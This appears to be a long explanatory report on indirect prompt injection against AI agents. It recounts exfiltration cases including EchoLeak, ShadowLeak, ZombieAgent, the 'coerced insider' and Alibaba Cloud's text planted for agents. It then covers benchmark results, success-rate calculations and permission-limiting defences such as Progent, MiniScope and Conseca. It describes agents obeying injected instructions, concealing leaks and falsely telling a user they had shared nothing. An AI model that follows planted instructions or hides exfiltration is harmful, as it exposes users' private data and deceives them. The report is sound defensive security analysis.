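| "Coerced insider", ChatGPT | A pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT | Connected Gmail | An internal service that different accounts could reach | Shut down that instance of the service |

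#### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack discovered by Aim Security. Copilot could answer an employee's question by searching the email and files the employee could open. An outsider sent the employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, its search could retrieve the outsider's message along with the relevant files. Copilot then put the private details in the address of an image, and the chat window automatically requested the image, which sent the details out.

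The attack got past all three of Microsoft's defences against it. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the message read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise one way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The Teams service was itself a confused deputy, because it used its approved status on behalf of an outsider whose own site the browser would have blocked.

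The employee would have seen at most something like a broken image. The outside email had also told Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer revealed its role. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June, after the fix. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

EchoLeak is an unusually clear example of an attack that defeated several defences in sequence, each of which would have stopped a simpler version. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which an injection caused concrete data exfiltration from a production system. That is doubtful, because Willison lists 14 earlier cases of what he regards as the same kind of attack, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

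#### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes gathering information and writing a report. Researchers at Radware connected it to a Gmail account that held an email from a personnel department and a message they had written themselves. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent read both. It found an employee's name and address in the first, then followed instructions in the second to include the name and address in a web request.

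The agent refused Radware's first attempts, which asked for the data openly. Later versions presented the request as routine personnel work and eventually worked reliably. This is some evidence that safety training helps, but an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works.

The request in EchoLeak came from the employee's browser, where a company could block or record it, but in ShadowLeak it came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not observe the leak on its own network. Radware also found that OpenAI restricted which addresses ChatGPT could load images from but set no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open directly, so data could still leave that way when the image route was closed.

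Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged the flaw on 3 September.

#### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. ChatGPT could no longer add a name or password to the end of an address.

Zvika Babo of Radware found a way around OpenAI's rule within months. The attacker supplied many complete addresses in advance, and ChatGPT conveyed the private data through the sequence of addresses it opened. It altered none of them, so it complied with the rule, which covered only the content of each address.

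Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several versions of the attack. One arrived by email and needed nothing from the user beyond an ordinary request involving Gmail. Another arrived in a file and could write lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory. The user had to share the file only once for ChatGPT to leak data in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using memory after a connector in the same chat, but Radware found that it could still use memory first and then a connector.

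Another version collected addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send them the same hostile message. Greshake and colleagues predicted this kind of worm in 2023. Radware also used the memory flaw in an attack that did not need to send data out. It altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed them. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but the company that runs OpenAI's bug-reporting programme reproduced the attack.

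#### The "coerced insider"

Check Point published its finding on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that can't contact other accounts' containers. But all the containers could reach the same internal service for installing software packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach notes to items in this service, and other accounts' containers could read those notes.

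Check Point used the notes to carry messages in both directions. An instruction in the victim's conversation told ChatGPT to check the notes for further tasks. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it. It also retrieved mail from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the mail where the attacker's own ChatGPT session could collect it. The attacker did not need the victim's password or a server to receive the data, as eSecurity Planet points out in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026).

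The victim first had to paste in a prompt, open a shared conversation or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured). That makes the attack harder to start than one that arrives by email, but people may not expect a shared conversation to trigger actions in their own account.

According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), ChatGPT left one trace, a small label reading "Talked to Gmail" that appeared with the answer. ChatGPT had already read the mail by then, so an attentive user could have noticed the access but not prevented it.

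### Why each repair closed only one outlet

Willison observes that companies promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually by blocking the route through which data left. The trifecta helps explain why they chose this fix, since that route is usually the only one of the three conditions a company can remove without losing much of the product. A mail assistant, for example, is useful because it can read private mail, including new messages from other people, so it needs both access to private data and exposure to untrusted content.

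But an agent has many outlets, each a specific piece of software. The ban on altered addresses blocked ShadowLeak's route but not ZombieAgent's. The February 2026 fix to the sandbox's name lookups did not close the route through the package service that Check Point reported in September. After each fix, the model still had the user's data and could still follow a stranger's instructions, so a researcher who found another way to transmit a few characters could get data out again.

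Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by removing certain links and images from incoming content. It also reportedly let organisations keep outside messages out of Copilot's searches in some situations. Because this second measure stops Copilot from reading those messages, it would also protect against ways of sending data out that nobody has found yet. However, Copilot may then miss a relevant message from a customer or supplier.

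OpenAI has also built a check called Safe Url, which it says detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. ChatGPT also compares web addresses with an independent index of the public web before loading them automatically. Unlike the earlier rule, which covered one technique, these measures cover a whole class of leaks.

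These safeguards still depend on where developers apply them. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, notes that limited leaks would remain possible and suggests stopping an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly. It also warns that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the safeguard and could build a new feature without it. The package service in Check Point's attack was an internal system, so a check on outside web addresses would probably not have covered it.

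Other companies face the same problem. Willison had praised Anthropic's design for preventing exfiltration through Claude's web-fetching tool, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it. OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved" and compares it to scams and social engineering.

### Alibaba Cloud's requests to its customers' agents

Companies, as well as criminals, sometimes plant instructions for agents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, admitted that its systems had sent customers' agents requests for information about the customers' computers.

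A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro discovered this while an agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool to look up his servers, databases and bills. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the error responses contained 7,153 bytes of text written for an AI agent. The text asked the agent to collect and submit:

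- the computer's login name, the email address in its Git settings (Git is a program for tracking changes to code) and its public internet address;
- the agent's name and model;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools.

The queries did not need any of this information. The developer did not supply it, and there is no evidence that any agent did, but Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

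He then checked whether someone had tampered with his connection. The responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. They also appeared when he used a different program, as long as it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. He ran these tests on his own computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company's reply settled where the text came from.

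Alibaba Cloud said on 2 December that the text was a security measure. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, the company said frequent requests by an agent had triggered its abuse protection, and that it wanted the information to distinguish attacks from normal use. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious activity, and to stop delivering them as prompts. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text after a single request. Alibaba Cloud might have flagged his account or computer because of his earlier hour of heavy use, but nobody has confirmed this.

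The company may have had good reasons to investigate automated abuse, but it could have blocked the requests or asked the customer openly. Instead, it addressed the agent and relied on the agent's access to seek information from the customer's computer that the company's own systems had no permission to collect.

The case also shows that "untrusted content" covers more than the phrase suggests, because any text the user didn't write could include a request the user never made. The developer had good reason to trust both the tool and the company, and Google's advice to avoid unverified sources wouldn't have helped him. A valid certificate proves who sent a response, but not that the user would want the agent to follow the instructions in it.

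### The invoice with and without the mailbox

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions, and the user attaches it to a new conversation with no accounts connected. The agent can read the invoice, the user's question and perhaps some saved memories. It might be able to send data out through a link, an image or a browsing tool.

The supplier already knows what the invoice says, so they would gain nothing from a leak of its contents. The rest of the agent's context could be more valuable, such as a competitor's lower offer that the user has typed in along with the agreed price. The supplier might want to see that offer. Getting the agent to report a false total would not require a way to send data out, but the user can catch the error by checking the sums.

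An attacker who writes an agent's instructions can steal the files a user uploads to it. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a flaw in the way ChatGPT's sandbox looked up domain names could expose these files. In a demonstration summarised in Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security*, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a doctor, and a user gave it lab results. The attacker's server received the patient's identity and ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked, ChatGPT confidently said it hadn't shared anything. An invoice could have leaked in the same way before OpenAI fixed the flaw, but the attacker would have received only data from that conversation.

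Now suppose the user connects their mailbox and asks the agent to find the invoice. The attack can unfold in a similar way to ShadowLeak:

1. The agent searches for the supplier's name. The results include the real invoice and a message from a stranger who has mentioned the supplier.
2. The agent opens both, and the stranger's instructions enter its context.
3. If the model follows them, it searches the mailbox again, this time for something the stranger wants, such as a contract or a password-reset message.
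4. The agent passes on what it finds through a web request, an image or, if the connection allows it, an email.
5. It checks the invoice and gives the user the correct total.

In this version, the supplier is innocent and the invoice is harmless. Anyone who can send the user mail can attempt the attack, which could expose every message in the account. Because the total is correct, the user has no reason to suspect anything. If the agent has also saved the stranger's instructions in its memory, disconnecting the mailbox will stop it from reading more mail, but the instructions may still affect the next conversation.

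## How often these attacks succeed, and what the kind of access changes

Current models ignore most injections, such as hostile instructions in an email. In one benchmark from July 2026, a single attempt against the most resistant model succeeded 0.2% of the time. But the risk also depends on the kind of access the agent has, which affects how many attempts an attacker gets and how much data a successful attack can expose.

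### How researchers test an agent

Most injection tests follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated setting, such as summarising unread email.
2. They plant an instruction in something the agent will read along the way, for instance the body of a message. It asks for a second, harmful action.
3. The agent works until it finishes.
4. The researchers check whether the harmful action took place.
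5. They repeat this with many tasks and instructions, and report the share of attacks that worked, called the attack success rate.

An early standard test of this kind was *AgentDojo* (2024), which contained 97 tasks and 629 security tests. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage, as well as a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo puts injections inside realistic content, in places where outside text would naturally appear. Ordinary code then checks the result, such as whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money, so the score doesn't depend on another language model's judgement. AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can do the harmful task when its user requests it directly, because an agent that can't make a bank transfer for its own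 user will also fail to make one for an attacker, even if it tries to follow the injected instruction.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo environments, with attacks entering by two routes, to see whether comparisons between models hold up when the route changes. But AgentDojo's designers described their attacks as relatively simple and listed agents that process images as a possible extension. The original test therefore leaves out agents that work from screenshots, where several recent models have been weakest. For its newer models, Anthropic publishes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

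Results also depend on how researchers count successes. VentureBeat describes two measures that Anthropic uses for browser agents. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, while the per-scenario rate is the share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeds. The per-scenario rate is higher and closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, since one success is enough. Researchers also choose whether to test the model alone or with the safeguards the company adds in its products, such as software that screens what the model reads.

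### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the agent responds, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak.

Researchers can automate the search for effective injections. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method in which one model proposes injections, the system under attack returns a probability score for each, and the attacking model uses the scores to improve its next proposal. Google then tests the finished injection on many conversations the attacking model has not seen, so the injection has to extract whatever private information each one contains. Google makes the attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker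 that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

Defences often look much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones, in which an attacker can study the finished defence and look for what its developers failed to anticipate. Google DeepMind evaluated several defences from the research literature alongside its own, and SecurityBrief reports that they greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules).

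A case from August 2026 shows how much the two kinds of result can differ. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called Auto Mode, in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's approval. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it. The firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, then designed an attack for this particular product and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs. He never told the model to do anything harmful. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and Rehberger had set up the site so that the agent's own reasonable steps led it to run his code.

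The 0% covers only the attacks in the test, so Heaton considers it much narrower than it sounds, though not dishonest. Even for those attacks, the true success rate may not be zero. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of a successful attack, 720 runs would still produce no successes about 49% of the time (0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.49). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

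### How recent models score

The clearest comparison between companies is in the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the document's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, including the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Company | Success within 15 attempts |
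|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, in which its own models do best, but the benchmark comes from another company and the gap is large. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so the order may have changed.

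Anthropic's next Opus model appears to have kept this resistance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusing a harmful request from a user and ignoring a stranger's instruction in a document are different abilities, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

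Cheaper models may be less resistant to these attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick and repetitive work, did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. But it largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

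The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment without any added safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

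Safeguards made much more difference to a later browser agent. VentureBeat reported that, with thinking on, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack in 129 scenarios had succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. "May have solved" is too strong for a result from one set of scenarios, especially given what happened to the other 0% result.

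OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies measure different things. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested only attacks on connectors that it already knew about, and reported a robustness score where higher is better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

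Public contests are less controlled but more demanding tests, because hundreds of people compete to find attacks that work. Gray Swan developed one such contest with government institutes in the UK and the US and several AI companies. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool calling, coding and computer use. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writes that participants also had to keep the user from noticing, and that at least some attacks worked against every model.

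The 3.2% figure averages strong models with weak ones, and participants could keep revising their attacks, so it doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. Capability was only weakly correlated with robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. They may have picked those attacks because they were safe to release, so this set isn't evidence that attacks rarely transfer between models.

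Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, most recently in August according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents. This contest should give a better idea of the risk in everyday use, because participants attack the products people run and not just the models inside them.

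### What people have found on the public web

Laboratory tests measure what happens when an agent reads a hostile instruction, but not how often it will come across one. In April 2026, Google published a study of injections on public websites. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, for known injection patterns. Its Gemini model and human reviewers then removed the false positives, according to SecurityWeek.

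Most of the prompt injections Google found were helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to keep agents away, attempts to improve search rankings, or pranks. A smaller number were malicious. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding several sites with commands meant to delete all the files on a visitor's machine, though Google thought such simple injections were unlikely to work. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

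These results are mildly reassuring about the web in early 2026, but they have large gaps. A search for known patterns misses new ones. Common Crawl contains mostly static pages, including blogs, forums and comments, and leaves out most social media. It has no private email or shared documents, where an attacker can choose a particular victim. The study also counted instructions on pages without measuring how often agents obeyed them.

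In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also studied live web pages. They point out that a site's owner, its contributors and outside attackers can all put instructions in them. So an agent that visits only reputable sites may still read hostile text in a comment.

### One hostile item or a thousand

A short calculation shows why the number of hostile items matters. Let p be the probability that an agent follows a hostile item when it reads one, and let n be the number of hostile items it reads. The agent resists a single item with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, it resists all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one successful attack is

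1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, an illustrative figure equal to half the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, one hostile item gives the attacker a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one attack succeeds rises to about 1% with ten items, 9.5% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand.

Here n is the number of hostile items the agent reads, which is far smaller than the number of messages in a mailbox. If a share h of the items is hostile and the agent reads m items, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − hp)ᵐ. With h = 1%, reading a thousand messages gives about a 1% chance of a successful attack. A spam filter can lower h, and an agent that opens only the messages it needs has a lower m.

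The kind of access also determines whether the attacker controls the number of attempts. A supplier who hides instructions in an invoice has to wait for the user to attach it, and if the attack fails, has to wait for the user to attach another. Someone who writes to a connected mailbox can send a second message. The Gray Swan figures give a rough idea of how much extra attempts help, since the success rate against Opus 5 was ten times higher over 15 attempts than over one.

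### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that one failed attempt is no evidence about whether the next will succeed. We can check this with published results by comparing the measured success rate over many attempts with the rate the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

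| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

In every case, the measured rate is lower than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in 10% of scenarios and never works in the rest. The average success rate is then 10% whether the attacker tries once or a thousand times in each scenario. The formula overstates the average risk from repeated attempts whenever the probability of success varies between scenarios. Similarly, if an attacker sends a thousand copies of one message to a mailbox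 and the agent ignores the first, it will probably ignore most of the others.

An attacker who learns from each failure raises the risk, because p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises with every attempt. An agent that saves a hostile instruction in its memory also raises it.

Without the independence assumption, the chance of at least one success can only be given as a range. If each of n items has probability p of succeeding, the range is from p to n × p. For ten items at 0.1%, that is 0.1% to 1%, so the assumption makes little practical difference. For a thousand items, it is 0.1% to 100%, which includes the 63% calculated by assuming independence. The calculation is therefore quite informative about a few files, but much less so about a mailbox that an agent will read for years.

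Limiting the number of items helps much less when p is high. An attack like Rehberger's succeeds at least 60% of the time, so a single item is already more likely than not to succeed. The damage then depends mainly on what the agent can reach.

### What a successful attack can reach

A comparison of the kinds of access has to consider both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do. A simple measure multiplies the probability of at least one success by the number of private documents the agent can reach. The table again uses p = 0.1% and assumes independence. All the other numbers are invented for illustration.

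| Arrangement | Hostile items read | Chance of a success | Private documents within reach | Chance × documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice attached, nothing else connected | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Invoice attached, mailbox also connected | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| One folder | 10 | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Mailbox in use for years | 1,000 | 63% | 10,000 | About 6,300 |

The attack is equally likely to work in the first two rows, but connecting the mailbox makes the expected loss 10,000 times larger. In both cases the user attached the same invoice, and the agent opened nothing else before it read the hostile text. The second and fourth rows have the same reach, so their expected losses differ only because of the number of hostile items. The folder has a lower expected loss than the attached invoice with a connected mailbox, although it exposes the agent to ten times as many hostile items.

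Multiplying by the number of documents gives each one equal weight, though their value varies. Losing a thousand newsletters may not matter, while a single password-reset message could let an attacker into another account. The measure also counts every document as exposed when an attack succeeds, which is only true if there is a way to send the data out.

A better model or a stronger safeguard reduces p, which lowers the figures in every row. For Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of about 60. Disconnecting the mailbox while the agent checks one attached invoice reduces the expected loss by a factor of 10,000 in this example, and it works just as well against an attack nobody has tested. However, it limits the user more, because the agent can no longer look up the price the supplier agreed to by email.

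The tests by Gray Swan and the AI companies compare models, tasks, safeguards and numbers of attempts, but they don't isolate the effect of the kind of access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 results come closest, because they separate attacks typed into the chat from attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. But they group an attached invoice with an email in a connected mailbox, because both are outside content. A direct test would give the same agent the same malicious invoice as an attachment with no accounts connected, as an attachment with a mailbox connected, and as a message it has to find for itself. It would need to record how often the attack worked and how much data leaked in each case.

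## Limiting permissions to the task

Developers can limit what an agent can do with a mailbox during each task instead of disconnecting the mailbox. Researchers have built several systems that set these limits automatically, and one blocks nearly all injected actions in two standard benchmarks. However, an agent can still misuse access that its task needs.

### Where to set the limits

The crudest way to limit an agent's permissions is to restrict which tools the model can see. But an agent that needs a sending tool to reply to one person can then use it to write to anyone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that their default settings let developers choose the tools but did not authorise each call. Software can close this gap by checking each call as the model makes it. It can refuse a call that the current step doesn't need, or allow a call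 only with certain inputs, such as one recipient's address.

Developers can also limit what a tool returns. A mail tool could return an invoice without the rest of the email thread, which would keep any private data and strangers' text in the thread out of the agent's context.

When an agent passes work to a second agent, it can pass on some of its permissions rather than all of them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose surrounding program limits the permissions for the whole task. The program sets this limit before the model reads anything in the repository, so text in the repository can't raise it. To start a sub-agent, the model must specify the sub-agent's permissions, all of which must fall within the limit.

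These checks should run where hostile text can't interfere with them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four ran their file access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code might also get past those checks. Operating systems avoid this by enforcing file permissions in the kernel, which ordinary programs can't change.

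### Progent: rules for every call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call an agent makes:

1. A language model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It has not yet received any outside content.
2. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the policy. It runs the call if a rule allows it. Otherwise it returns an explanation, so that the agent can try something else.
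3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the call's result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that tests logical statements, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. If not, Progent adopts it automatically. If it would, the change needs approval.

Progent adopts a new policy without approval only if every call it allows is already allowed by the current policy. A hostile email might cause the model to propose a rule that allows sending mail to a stranger, but the solver would detect that the rule permits something new, and Progent would not adopt it without approval.

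For the invoice, a policy in Progent's style could look like this:

```
Fixed rules
  forbid  send_mail
  forbid  open_web_page

Rules for this task
  allow   search_mail      when sender == supplier_address and limit <= 5
  allow   read_message     when id == any
  allow   read_attachment  when id == any
```

Progent applies the fixed rules first, and later changes to the task rules cannot override them. It also blocks any call that matches no rule, such as one to delete a message. Once the search has found the supplier's messages, the model can replace "any" with their ID numbers. This change only narrows the policy, so it needs no approval.

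With this policy, a message from a stranger who mentions the supplier doesn't appear in the search results. Even if the invoice itself contains hostile instructions, the agent has no tool for sending data out. It could still report a false total, or leak data through its answer, because Progent checks tool calls but not the text the agent writes. The policy would not have stopped EchoLeak, which leaked data through an image in Copilot's answer. It also means that if a different person at the supplier agreed the price, the agent can't find that message without approval for a wider search.

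### MiniScope: the smallest scopes for a plan

Progent's rules can cover individual inputs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. MiniScope uses each service's documentation to determine which operations every scope permits. The agent starts without any permissions, and a request then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent writes a plan of the tool calls it intends to make.
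2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. If the agent lacks any of them, the user can allow the access once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
4. The agent makes its calls, and MiniScope blocks those outside the granted scopes.

The calculation is an optimisation problem. Let x(v) be 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let c(v) be the number of operations that v permits. MiniScope minimises

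Σ c(v) · x(v),

on condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately may give a worse result. Suppose one scope permits the first call and four unrelated operations, another permits the second call and five more, and a third permits both calls and six others. Separate choices would give the agent 11 operations, while the third scope alone would give it eight. Such choices are common in practice: more than one scope permits 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar.

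Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to answer an email about an event. The email contains a request to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, it needs a new scope, and the user gets a prompt about deleting mail, which should look out of place.

Even the smallest scope can be very broad, as with Gmail's read-only scope. Zhu and colleagues chose scopes over permissions for individual items because they expected that users who had to approve each item would start approving everything.

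Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger. Permission to send mail may add only a few operations, but it gives an attacker a way to get data out. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set of scopes. One set might let an agent read more calendars, and another might let it change more settings. Neither set contains the other, so "least privilege" doesn't determine which to choose.

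### Conseca: a policy written before the agent reads

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the whole policy before the agent reads any untrusted text. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the date, folder names and known email addresses. For each tool, it writes whether the agent may use it, with what inputs, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the policy throughout the task and, if it refuses a call, gives the agent the written reason.

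The policy never changes in response to what the agent reads, so a malicious email can't loosen it. But the policy also can't account for anything the model hasn't read. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in their manager's email, the model has to write the policy without seeing those tasks. Trusting more context allows a more precise policy but gives attackers more places to put instructions, since even an email address can be long enough to contain them.

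In one example, a user named Alice wants the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send mail only from Alice, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. It doesn't restrict the body of the message, so an employee could still try to get the agent to send them something confidential.

### How the three systems performed

| System | Test set | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Cost |
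|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | Down from 39.9% to 1.0% | About as many as without it | Extra model calls; approval for 6% of policy updates |
| Progent | ASB, with ten kinds of agent | Down from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many as without it | Extra model calls |
| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more time; prompts for 18–60% of simulated requests |
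| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks | No rate; one planted email | 12.0 on average, against 14.0 without limits | Up to seconds per task to write the policy |

Only Progent has a measured attack rate. For their main results, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every policy change, so the solver's check could not stop a bad one. Even a policy that never changed after the first step reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Attacks designed to manipulate the policy updates raised the rate only slightly.

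The drop from 39.9% overstates what a user of a current model would gain, because that agent ran on GPT-4o, an old and vulnerable model. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The AgentDojo policies also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so the test measures protection against unwanted actions better than protection against unnecessary reading. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that hostile tool results could cause Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver prevents this only if the reviewer rejects the bad changes.

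Software should calculate permissions instead of leaving the choice to a language model. In MiniScope's tests, proprietary models chose the smallest set of scopes in 70–83% of cases, and open models in only 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their tools needed. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail connector had tools only for reading mail but requested permission to change and delete it.

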